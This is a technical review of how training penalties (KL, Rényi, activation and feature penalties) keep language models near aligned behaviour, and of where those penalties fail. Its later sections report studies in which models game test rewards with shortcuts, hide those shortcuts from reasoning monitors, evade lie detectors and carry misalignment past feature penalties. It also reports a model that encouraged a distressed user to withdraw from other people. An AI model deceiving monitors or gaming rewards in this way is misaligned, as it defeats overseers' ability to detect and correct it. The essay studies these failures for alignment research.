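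Light tails alone do not ensure safety, though. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens if quality and error are light-tailed and independent of each other, and quality has no upper limit. They doubt that quality and error are independent in practice, and suggest that this dependence explains why earlier researchers saw quality fall under heavy optimisation.

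El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error distribution can decide whether further optimisation is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a case in which the size of the error depends on the true goal, and in that case a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) later created heavy tails on purpose in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on rewards raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps their order but stretches the extremes. Under a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose at first and then collapsed. The same happened without stretched rewards when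 they trained a model to find meaningless token sequences that fool a reward model.

They also tried a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which counts large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. With this penalty the stronger model's score rose and levelled off. The divergence of order 2 is

ln Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y)

and for the three policies in the table it is 9.7, 19.3 and 29.0 nats. A limit of 1 nat on this quantity excludes all three, while the same limit on KL admits them. As a penalty with a fixed coefficient it is less secure. With a coefficient of 1, the reward gain of 95 in the last row still far exceeds the penalty of 29.

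The comparison with KL also doesn't fully control for the strength of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 for both penalties, and the Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL, so some of the benefit may have come simply from a stronger penalty.

### The right value with the wrong slope

A language model has far too many possible answers for a computer to add up the KL formula exactly. Training programs therefore estimate it from the tokens the model has just written. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. Two estimators are common:

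K1 = −ln ρ

K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

The K1 and K3 estimators both give the true KL divergence on average, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. But training uses the gradient of the divergence, and a correct average value does not guarantee a correct gradient. A program can either subtract the estimate from the reward, which changes how strongly training promotes the sampled tokens, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly.

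Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, derive the average slope for each combination and find that only K1 in the reward gives the correct one. The table below applies their formulas to two answers that each have a probability of 50 per cent under the reference model. In the table, p is the current probability of one answer, β is 1, and positive numbers are pushes back towards the reference. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' results from training models with seven and eight billion parameters on mathematics problems.

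| Estimator and place | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.097 | 0.198 | 0.045 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.490 | Stable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.003 | −0.202 | −0.445 | Collapsed |

When the K1 estimate of divergence is used in the loss, its gradient averages to zero because the probabilities must always add up to 1. The penalty therefore adds only noise and doesn't keep the model near its starting point. A developer who plotted the estimated divergence during training would see the correct value and might not notice that the penalty wasn't limiting it.

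K3 in the reward pushes the model away from the reference. K3 is never negative, so it lowers the reward of every sampled token, even one that has become too rare. At p = 0.9, K3 penalizes the answer that has fallen from 50 to 10 per cent by 2.39 and the other answer by 0.14, so training makes the rare answer even rarer. K1 instead gives the rare answer a bonus of 1.61. In this example, K3 in the reward makes the reference an unstable equilibrium, like Einstein's universe, though the push is very weak close to it. In the experiments, using K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every coefficient tested.

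K3 in the loss does pull the policy back toward the reference, but its gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, calculated token by token, rather than that of the divergence in the formula. The two forces are almost equal near the reference but very different further away. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.25, the policy settles at p = 0.98 with K1 in the reward and at p = 0.89 with K3 in the loss.

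Putting K1 in the reward also produced better models. At β = 0.05, the seven-billion-parameter model trained this way scored on average 6 per cent higher (in relative terms) on mathematics, and 19 per cent higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, than the one trained with K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues measured entropy and the swapped divergence during training but could not use them to explain the difference.

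Two other corrections give the correct slope when the answers come from the current policy. One uses either estimator in both the reward and the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that the other, putting half the square of ln ρ (known as K2) in the loss, also works. Neither guarantee holds exactly when the answers come from an older policy. Even so, when Shah and colleagues trained on answers from policies several updates old, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss kept training stable in runs that were unstable without a penalty.

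### Holding behaviour during fine-tuning

Companies that sell access to a model often let customers fine-tune it on their own data. This can change far more of the model's behavior than the customer intended. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty prevents such misalignment. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on subtly harmful answers in four fields, using 5,400 examples for each. The penalty had a coefficient of 0.1 and measured divergence from the original model on the training examples. A second model then judged the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions and to new questions from the field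 used for training.

| Field of training | Harmful general answers, no penalty | Harmful general answers, KL penalty | Harmful answers in the field, no penalty | Harmful answers in the field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Law | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty cut harmful general answers by at least 90 per cent in every field. It also cut what the model learned from its training data by between 31 and 62 per cent. The researchers included the second measurement to check whether the penalty interferes with learning a narrow task, and they found that it does, although the loss may be welcome with data like these.

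An arithmetic task with swapped symbols, in which a plus sign might mean division, shows the penalty's drawback more clearly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the swapped versions to between 30 and 38 per cent. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0 or 1 per cent, the same as before training. The penalty discourages any departure from the reference model, harmful or useful, and the reference model almost never gives the correct answers to this task.

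The penalty did less harm on more realistic tasks. On questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 44.6 per cent with the penalty and 41.6 without it. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a smaller model's score rose from 66.3 per cent to 87.7 with the penalty and to 90.7 without it. Most of the fine-tuning figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

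Another defence avoided most of these drawbacks. Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5 per cent ordinary instruction examples into the training data, chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than the aligned model does. Harmful general answers fell to between 0.3 and 1.5 per cent, and the model learned both the swapped arithmetic and its narrow task, the latter as well as it did without any defence. Its answers were less coherent than with the KL penalty but more coherent than with no defence.

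This comparison covers only a penalty measured on the training examples. A developer could instead measure divergence on ordinary questions, which would leave the model freer to learn the new task while keeping its other behaviour close to the original. The effectiveness of such a penalty would depend on how well the chosen questions represent everything else the model does. Both penalties act only during training, and Kaczér and colleagues cite evidence that a little further training without a penalty can bring the misalignment back.

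### Keeping, resetting and dropping the penalty

Early systems trained on human ratings put K1 in the reward, and some adjusted β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value. GRPO popularized putting K3 in the loss. Verma reports that nearly every implementation of GRPO still does this, and advises developers to move the penalty into the reward.

Other developers have dropped the penalty. Shah and colleagues report that the designers of the DAPO method argued that a model learning to reason should be free to explore, and that leaving out the reference model saves memory. Prime-RL, a widely used training library, appears to have removed its KL loss term. Some of Shah and colleagues' own results support this choice. Stronger penalties lowered scores on mathematics, and the run without a penalty did best on a code-reasoning task. In both cases a program could check the answers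 exactly, so the reward had few errors whose effects a penalty could limit.

A compromise is to keep the penalty but replace the reference model with the current model from time to time. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between training with and without a KL term when answers come from older policies. But each reset moves the target. If the model reaches the optimum before every reset and the reward stays the same, then after n rounds its policy is proportional to

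π_ref(y)·exp(n·r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original reference model. Ten rounds with β = 1 therefore lead to the same policy as one round with β = 0.1, and a reward error of 0.1 can then multiply an answer's probability by 7.4 instead of 1.22. Resets limit how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves in total.

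## Does the target behaviour survive after the penalty is removed?

The behaviour survives as long as nobody changes the model's weights and users keep to ordinary requests. It lasts because nothing disturbs it, and there is no restoring force to bring it back if something does. Further training can undo it quickly, and some conversations can shift it without changing the weights.

A penalty acts only while training runs. When training stops, the task loss and the penalty both stop pushing on the weights (the parameters that training adjusted), which stay where they are. Every setting of the weights is then an equilibrium, like every position of a book on a level table. A nudged book stays near its old place, so the equilibrium counts as stable, but the book does not return to that place, as a marble in a bowl would.

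If training resumes without the penalty, the target is usually no longer an equilibrium, because nothing opposes the push from the task loss. Similarly, if Λ were removed from Einstein's static universe, nothing would oppose gravity, and with his estimate of the radius the universe would collapse completely in about 19 million years. Starting closer to the exact balance delays the collapse only when Λ is present.

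After training, the weights change only if someone trains the model further, compresses it (by rounding or deleting weights) or edits it directly. Using the model changes the conversation but not the weights.

### Resistance and rebound

Developers pre-train a language model on a vast body of text, then align it by training it on much less data to behave as they want. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that aligned models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to what they learned in pre-training. The paper divides elasticity into resistance, the tendency of a pre-trained model to keep its original behaviour, and rebound, the tendency of an aligned model to return faster the further alignment has moved it. It formally defines a model as elastic if a simple procedure, using far less data than alignment did, brings the model back to within a fixed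 distance of its earlier state.

To test resistance, they fine-tuned three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and saved each at three stages. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and vice versa. In all 27 comparisons, across three datasets, the training loss was lower when the later version was trained on the earlier one's answers, by between 0.0002 and 0.096.

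This is weak evidence of a pull. Training in the two directions uses different texts, and a model's loss on a text depends partly on how predictable the text is. If the earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, training backwards would give a lower loss even without any resistance.

Ji and colleagues tested this more directly in their rebound experiments. They trained models with two and seven billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more positive examples started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The decline was steep at first and then levelled off.

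Unless the crossing of these curves is noise, the earlier training must have changed something that the score does not measure. If the speed of the fall depended only on a model's current score, a model that started higher could never finish below another that received the same training.

Ji and colleagues also compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and versions of the small model TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pre-training. More parameters and more pre-training both made the first fall steeper and the later decline slower. Rebound also appeared in a 72-billion-parameter model and with a different training algorithm. It appeared when the researchers used negative examples first, too, so it is not specific to good behaviour.

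### A theorem about joint training

Ji and colleagues explain elasticity with a theorem about data compression. A model that predicts text can also compress it, because a token that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. A model with a lower training loss can therefore compress the training text into a smaller file.

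The theorem concerns a model that jointly compresses a very large pre-training dataset (D₁), a smaller alignment dataset (D₂) and a very small dataset for later fine-tuning (D₃). If D₁ is k times as large as D₂, adding a little of D₃ changes the compression of D₂ about k times as much as the compression of D₁. With a thousand times as much pre-training data as alignment data, fine-tuning would worsen the compression of the alignment data about a thousand times as much as the compression of the pre-training data.

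Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. When someone pulls on the pair, each spring stretches in inverse proportion to its stiffness. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, so the small alignment dataset is the weaker spring and stretches more.

The proof assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities of the answers in each follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are far more common than the rest. Ji and colleagues name this second assumption as the main limitation of their theory. The inverse relation does not need it, however. Let L₁ and L₂ be the average losses on D₁ and D₂. A model trained fully on both minimises |D₁|L₁ + |D₂|L₂, where the bars denote size. At a minimum, a small change in the model leaves this sum the same to first order, so

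|D₁|·ΔL₁ = −|D₂|·ΔL₂

This is the balance of slopes from the earlier sections, with dataset size in place of the penalty coefficient and a minus sign that the published theorem lacks. Ji and colleagues conclude that new data worsens the compression of both datasets, but to first order that is impossible, because when one loss rises the other must fall. Their proof gets matching signs by dropping a term as large as the one it keeps. Which loss rises depends on the new data. Examples that resemble pre-training text would raise the loss on the alignment data, while examples that resemble the alignment data would raise the loss on the pre-training data. The theorem therefore does not establish a general pull towards pre-training.

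The theorem also differs from practice because developers train on the datasets one after another. Suppose that a million pre-training examples answer a certain kind of request with a refusal 10 per cent of the time, and a thousand alignment examples do so 99 per cent of the time. A model that fitted all the examples jointly would refuse 10.1 per cent of the time. A real aligned model refuses far more often because it saw the alignment data last. A model could also fit both datasets by learning to tell a chat request from a web page, but then the datasets would no longer compete, and the theorem depends on that competition.

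The spring comparison also fails because a stretched spring contracts as soon as someone lets go, while an aligned model stays as it is until someone trains it again.

### A rival account of rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive rebound from the training step itself. Fine-tuning on example answers changes a model in proportion to the difference between the probabilities in the data and the model's own probabilities. Huang and colleagues call the data's share of this difference the driving force and the model's share the rebound force. Let s be the probability that the model behaves as wanted. In the simplest version of their formula, the rebound force is

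−s·N₊ + (1 − s)·N₋

where N₊ measures how narrow the model's wanted replies are and N₋ does the same for its unwanted ones. Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the individual replies. It is 1 if the model always uses the same words and 0.1 if it chooses evenly among ten replies.

If a model refuses harmful requests 90 per cent of the time and spreads its other replies evenly over a hundred possibilities, the rebound force is −0.899 with one fixed refusal and −0.089 with ten equally likely refusals. The force opposes whichever behaviour dominates after weighting by narrowness, good or bad, and its formula has no term for pre-training. The force is multiplied by the training step size, so it vanishes when training stops.

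To test the role of narrowness, the researchers aligned models on four sets of safe replies to the same harmful requests. The first set used a single refusal, the second used ten refusals, the third contained full answers written by a model, and the fourth contained those answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on more varied replies became safer. They also lost safety more slowly afterwards than the other models at the same level of safety.

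This held even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety, which Huang and colleagues treat as a way to isolate the rebound force. The isolation is imperfect because they had already trained every model on the dataset used in the later training before aligning it.

Huang and colleagues also found that bad behaviour is as easy to reverse as good. Models that had become broadly misaligned recovered after a few steps of training on harmless data, but a few more steps on the bad data brought the misalignment back. It returned faster in models whose original training had lasted longer, even though the researchers had first brought every model back to the same behavioural score.

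The models' probabilities also retained traces of the safety training. In one run, a two-billion-parameter model gave each token of the safe answers a typical probability of 25 per cent before safety training. In models whose safety scores had returned to the starting level after the training was reversed, the figure was 32 to 35 per cent, and it was higher after longer safety training. Some of the rise may come from the reversal itself, which used text on similar subjects. But if the models had simply returned to their pre-trained state, the probabilities would not depend on how long the safety training had lasted. A safety test that measures only behaviour would miss this difference.

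### Which examples undo alignment?

The idea of a pull towards pre-training has some support. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples from a set of 15,000. They chose the examples at random, or took those with the largest or mid-sized gradients. They measured each fine-tuned model's KL divergence from both the pre-trained and the aligned model, and the share of harmful requests it answered.

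| Model | Gradients of the chosen examples | KL from pre-trained model | KL from aligned model | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Largest | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Random choice | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Middling | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Largest | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Random choice | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
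| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Middling | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Training on examples with large gradients left the models closer to their pre-trained versions and further from their aligned ones. Many of these examples asked for a very short answer where the aligned model would have written a long one. The models may therefore begin to revert because of this difference in format, since learning to give short answers undoes part of their alignment training.

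Evidence from the weights is weaker. Bach and colleagues checked whether these gradients point from the aligned weights towards the pre-trained ones. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the similarity was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium ones. The corresponding LLaMA figures were 0.104 and 0.102. The middle layers showed no difference. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

In a longer test, the models learned four harmless tasks in turn. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen answered an average of 36.7 per cent of harmful requests across the four stages. Choosing training examples with middling gradients reduced this to 10.2 per cent, while a KL penalty, which had worked well against emergent misalignment, reduced it only to 33.5 per cent. The corresponding averages for LLaMA were 44.2, 18.3 and 43.6 per cent. Results varied widely between stages, but the three methods ranked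 in the same order on both models.

### Random changes to the weights

Compression and accidental damage also change the weights, but no gradient guides these changes. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied such changes by adding random numbers to the weights of four aligned models with seven or eight billion parameters. Small additions, within what they call the safety basin, left the refusal rate almost unchanged, but beyond a certain size, safety dropped almost all at once. They report that the models were completely broken once the length of the change (the square root of the sum of its squares) exceeded half that of the original weights.

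Despite its name, a safety basin is more like the flat top of a cliff than a bowl. Nothing in it pushes the weights back to the centre, so a model displaced within it stays displaced but behaves the same.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured how common the harmless directions are by adding random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. They found, with 99 per cent confidence, that more than 90 per cent of directions left its safety score unchanged. They also found similar basins for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, whereas Peng and colleagues had reported a basin only for safety and a gradual decline in ability.

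The flatness partly reflects how researchers score the answers. Chen and colleagues scored each answer as right or wrong, and when they measured probabilities instead, the landscape became smooth. The probability that a model refuses can fall for some time before the model stops refusing.

Training can leave the basin much sooner than a random change can. Chen and colleagues compared different directions at equal distances:

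- Along a fine-tuning direction that used data similar to the original training data, the model behaved much as it did along a random one.
- Fine-tuning on a different kind of instruction data gave a narrower basin.
- Fine-tuning on harmful data destroyed safety quickly but left mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact.
- Along the worst direction they could find, every ability failed at the smallest distance they tried.

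A model can pass a test with random changes to its weights and still fail after a little fine-tuning, because it has so many weights. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction has an average overlap of about √(2/(πn)) with any one chosen direction. For seven billion weights, this is about one part in 100,000, so a random change half as long as the weight vector moves the model along a given dangerous direction by only about five millionths of that vector's length. Training computes which direction changes the answers and moves the weights that way. Similarly, Einstein's universe, when filled with radiation, is stable against lumps but not against a change in overall size.

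Peng and colleagues' fine-tuning results illustrate this. LLaMA2 had a larger basin than a related model, Vicuna, but after fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples, LLaMA2 answered 85.2 per cent of harmful requests and Vicuna 89.2 per cent. When the researchers mixed an equal number of safe examples into a harmful dataset, LLaMA2's rate stayed at 0.2 per cent. The safe examples pushed the model towards safe behaviour during training, which the basin could not do.

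Model size also has opposite effects in the two settings. Chen and colleagues found that basins grow with size, while Ji and colleagues found that rebound also strengthens with size. Larger models may therefore be harder to damage accidentally but easier to return to their earlier behaviour through further training.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, tried to identify the dangerous directions in advance. They subtracted the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version and called the result the alignment direction. The model stayed safe when its weights were moved far along this direction, but it quickly lost safety along directions taken from harmful fine-tuning, which were almost perpendicular to it. Being perpendicular to the alignment direction cannot fully explain the loss of safety, because random directions are also almost perpendicular to it and do little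 harm.

Their remedy is a quadratic penalty on movement perpendicular to the alignment direction. In tests where up to a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, it cut the average share of unsafe answers from 21.5 to 4.1 per cent without reducing task accuracy. Since nearly every movement is perpendicular to a given direction, the penalty may work largely by keeping the model close to its old weights. Whoever fine-tunes the model must also apply the penalty each time, and someone who wants to remove the safety training can leave it out.

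### Character in conversation

A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but its activations, the numbers it computes from the text, change with every token. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used activations to track whether a model keeps the helpful assistant character that developers train it to have.

They asked three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and recorded the average activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all the roles from each model's ordinary activations to get a direction called the Assistant Axis. A model's position on this axis measures how much it is acting like its usual self.

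Another language model then played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but drifted away when the simulated user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In some conversations the drift ended in serious harm, with a model encouraging a distressed user to withdraw from other people.

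The measurements suggest that most of this drift follows the latest user message, rather than building on earlier drift in a runaway like the expansion of Einstein's universe. The content of that message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position, but only 10 per cent of the variation in how far the position had changed since the previous reply. In control terms, the equilibrium seems to move with the conditions. The evidence is incomplete, because each message also depends on the conversation so far, and the researchers did not report a test that predicts a model's position from its previous position and the latest message together.

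The same model can also return to the Assistant character. In one case a user told Qwen to play a dealer in inside information, and it complied with several unethical requests. After the user asked a series of ordinary questions that called for explanations, the model's position returned to the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated trials. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of an "Assistant attractor". The return still needed suitable messages from the user, so it does not show that the model would recover while the user kept pushing it away from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

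Their remedy, called activation capping, adds the missing restoring force from outside. At each token, the program measures the activations' position along the axis and, if it is below a set minimum, raises it to that minimum. If the minimum is 10 and the position is 6, for example, the program adds 4 units in the Assistant direction. The researchers set the minimum at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

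Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent on prompts designed to make the models adopt a harmful character. Scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not get worse. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same tests, so the figures may somewhat overstate how well capping works. When they replayed the conversations that had gone wrong, the capped models no longer encouraged isolation and instead suggested contact with other people.

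Capping works only while it is switched on, because it doesn't change the weights. All the models were openly available and had no training in extended reasoning, and the long conversations used simulated users, so the size of the effect in current commercial systems is unknown. The axis is also an imperfect measure of harm. A model playing an angel and one playing a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

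## Can a model satisfy the penalty and still leave the target behaviour?

A model can satisfy the penalty and still leave the target behaviour if its behaviour can shift without changing the penalised measurement. The penalty does not resist such a shift, however large its coefficient. Whether the model drifts that way depends on where the task loss pushes it and how long training lasts.

### Directions without a restoring force

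Let m be the measured quantity and m\* the level the developers want. A quadratic penalty, (k/2)(m − m\*)², pushes the parameters with the force

−k(m − m\*)∇m

where ∇m lists how strongly each parameter affects m. The force always points along ∇m. A small movement at right angles to ∇m leaves m unchanged and meets no resistance. A larger k can rescue a target that fails the curvature test along ∇m, but it adds nothing in the other directions. Most of those directions are harmless because they change nothing the developers care about. The dangerous ones change the behaviour but not m.

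Suppose a model writes code, and a program rewards it if the code passes some tests. The model sometimes takes a shortcut, such as returning the expected answers without solving the problem. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and often mention the shortcut there. Let s be the share of tasks on which the model takes a shortcut, and d the share of those shortcuts that it discloses. A penalty on disclosed shortcuts acts on the share of tasks that have one, m = s·d. If the penalty holds m at 9 per cent, the model may take shortcuts on 10 per cent of tasks and disclose nine in ten of them, or take them on 90 per cent and disclose one in ten. In both cases m can be measured without error, unlike the heavy-tailed rewards discussed earlier.

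To see which way training goes, let each shortcut earn b and each disclosed shortcut cost c. Training then minimises −b·s + c·s·d. If s and d can vary freely between 0 and 1, they move at the rates

ṡ = b − c·d

ḋ = −c·s

Disclosure (d) falls as long as the model takes any shortcuts (s). Shortcuts fall only while d is above b/c, so either they disappear before d reaches that threshold, or d drops below it and shortcuts become advantageous again. The table starts from s = 0.3 and d = 0.9, with b = 1.

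| Penalty coefficient c | Course of training | Final share of tasks with shortcuts | Final penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shortcuts rise from the start | 100% | 0 |
| 1.5 | Shortcuts fall to 19%, then rise | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | Shortcuts fall to zero | 0% | 0 |

The penalty ends at zero in all three runs, so the developers cannot tell from its value which outcome they got. In this example, the honest outcome requires c above 1.67. If disclosure adapts four times as fast as the shortcuts, the threshold doubles to 3.33.

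Even the honest outcome may not last. If random sampling keeps shortcuts at 1 per cent of tasks in the third run, the penalty keeps reducing disclosure, and shortcuts eventually become advantageous again. This takes about 27 times as long as the shortcuts took to disappear.

### An accident at Google

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. The paper uses the run to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

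Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The figures therefore do not describe Argon itself. The 61 per cent fall was in the frequency of words related to hacking, while solution characteristics associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common.

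These figures measure different things. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent shortcuts rose from 11 to 46, and disclosed ones fell from 89 to 80. Disclosed shortcuts fell by only about a tenth, so most of the 61 per cent fall in suspicious words must come from a change in wording. A developer who counted suspicious words would have concluded that shortcuts had fallen by more than half, although they had risen by about a quarter.

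In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout training. This suggests that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. It does not show that the penalty caused the additional shortcuts, since the reward for passing the tests would favour those anyway.

In 2025, before this accident, Bowen Baker and co-authors at OpenAI reported that penalising suspicious reasoning can teach a model to hide misbehaviour from the monitor, a second model that reads the reasoning. They proposed training only against monitors that see the model's outputs and not its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this precaution can fail too. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may also learn to write safe-looking reasoning. Harmless-looking reasoning can also make a rewarded output more likely, because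 reasoning influences the output that follows it, so training reinforces that reasoning as well. In the example above, d can therefore fall even if the penalty does not act on it directly.

Written reasoning is also an incomplete record to begin with. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned about this before these accidents, and at the start of Google's run, the written reasoning left out about one in nine shortcuts.

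### When the measurement holds up

OpenAI made a similar mistake with much less apparent effect. During part of the training of several released models, the grader models that scored their outputs also had access to their written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses OpenAI's investigation. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of the training attempts. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and a measure of how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on that measure.

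Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion and thinks the evidence removes about 80 per cent of the extra worry. Its main reservation concerns rare statements. If the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, the model could learn to stop mentioning it while the general measure stayed the same. The training run was also so large that pressure too weak to detect in the grader could still matter. Redwood Research guesses that the run used ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning swayed the grader 1 per cent of the time, this would have affected up to 1.5 billion of them.

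The two accidents are compatible because Google's penalty targeted shortcuts directly, while the scores from OpenAI's graders seem to have depended little on the reasoning, which corresponds to a very small c. Cheng observes that Gemini models control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's models do. If so, disclosure may adapt faster in Gemini models, though nobody has tested whether this explains the difference between the two accidents.

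In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) give clearer evidence that a penalty can produce real honesty. They built a dataset of 65,000 examples that pair truthful and deceptive answers, and used a lie detector when labelling answers for training. They then tested whether the trained models had become honest or had learned to evade the detector. With GRPO, some models evaded the detector and deceived more than 85 per cent of the time. GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught a large enough share of lies or the KL penalty was strong enough. Another method, DPO, kept deception below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates.

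These results fit the two-variable example. A better detector catches more lies, so lying stops increasing the reward before the model learns to evade the detector. A KL penalty resists changes in how the model lies as well as how often, which keeps its answers close to the kind the detector works on. DPO learns from answers collected in advance, so training does not reward new forms of evasion that the model discovers.

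*The Obfuscation Atlas* tests a related method in a more natural setting, where a model learns on its own to hard-code the expected test results. Training penalises the model when a detector finds signs of deception in its activations. Some models remain honest, but others become deceptive in ways the detector misses, in some cases by changing their activations. A model can therefore remain deceptive even when the penalty is based on its internal activations.

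### Blocking features inside a model

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) describe in unusual detail a model that gets round a penalty on its internal activations. They wanted to prevent emergent misalignment, which Kaczér and colleagues had tackled with a KL penalty. They used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and a sparse autoencoder, which splits a layer's activations into many features, each ideally standing for one recognisable concept.

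To choose which features to penalise, the researchers compared the original model with a misaligned version and found the features whose activity had changed most. They then tested these candidates by artificially changing their activity. A useful feature had to make the original model misbehave when pushed one way and the misaligned model behave better when pushed the other way. They kept 20 features from the 20th of the model's 32 layers.

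During fine-tuning, the penalty compares these features with their values in a frozen copy of the original model. For a feature that rises with misalignment, it is

λ·max(0, z − z_base)²

where z is the feature's current activity, z_base its activity in the original model, and λ the penalty coefficient. For a feature that falls with misalignment, the two values change places. The penalty is a one-sided restoring force, so it opposes movement towards misalignment and ignores movement the other way.

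The training tasks taught the model to give bad advice on subjects such as finance and health, or to write insecure code. The researchers wanted it to learn the bad behaviour on the chosen subject without spreading it to others. Averaged over six subjects, a coefficient of 13,000 reduced emergent misalignment by 93 per cent. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by 4.14 per cent in relative terms. The same 20 features, found with financial advice, worked for all six subjects, while 20 random features had no effect. The method also balanced safety and task learning better than a KL penalty.

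Stronger penalties make more answers incoherent. In the financial advice case, misaligned answers to unrelated questions fell from 40 per cent without a penalty to 21 per cent at a coefficient of 1,000, with hardly any incoherence. A coefficient of 100,000 reduced them to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were incoherent.

All these results come from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. In a model trained for two passes with a coefficient of 3,000, misalignment reached about 32 per cent. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not become active again.

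The researchers tested whether the layers after layer 20, which the penalty does not act on, had learned to restore the bad behaviour. Misalignment returned even when the researchers froze those layers. They then took a model in which it had returned and, for every token it generated, replaced the activations at layer 20 with those of the original model. The misaligned answers disappeared, although the later layers were unchanged. The harmful signal must therefore have been present at layer 20 in a form that the 20 features did not capture.

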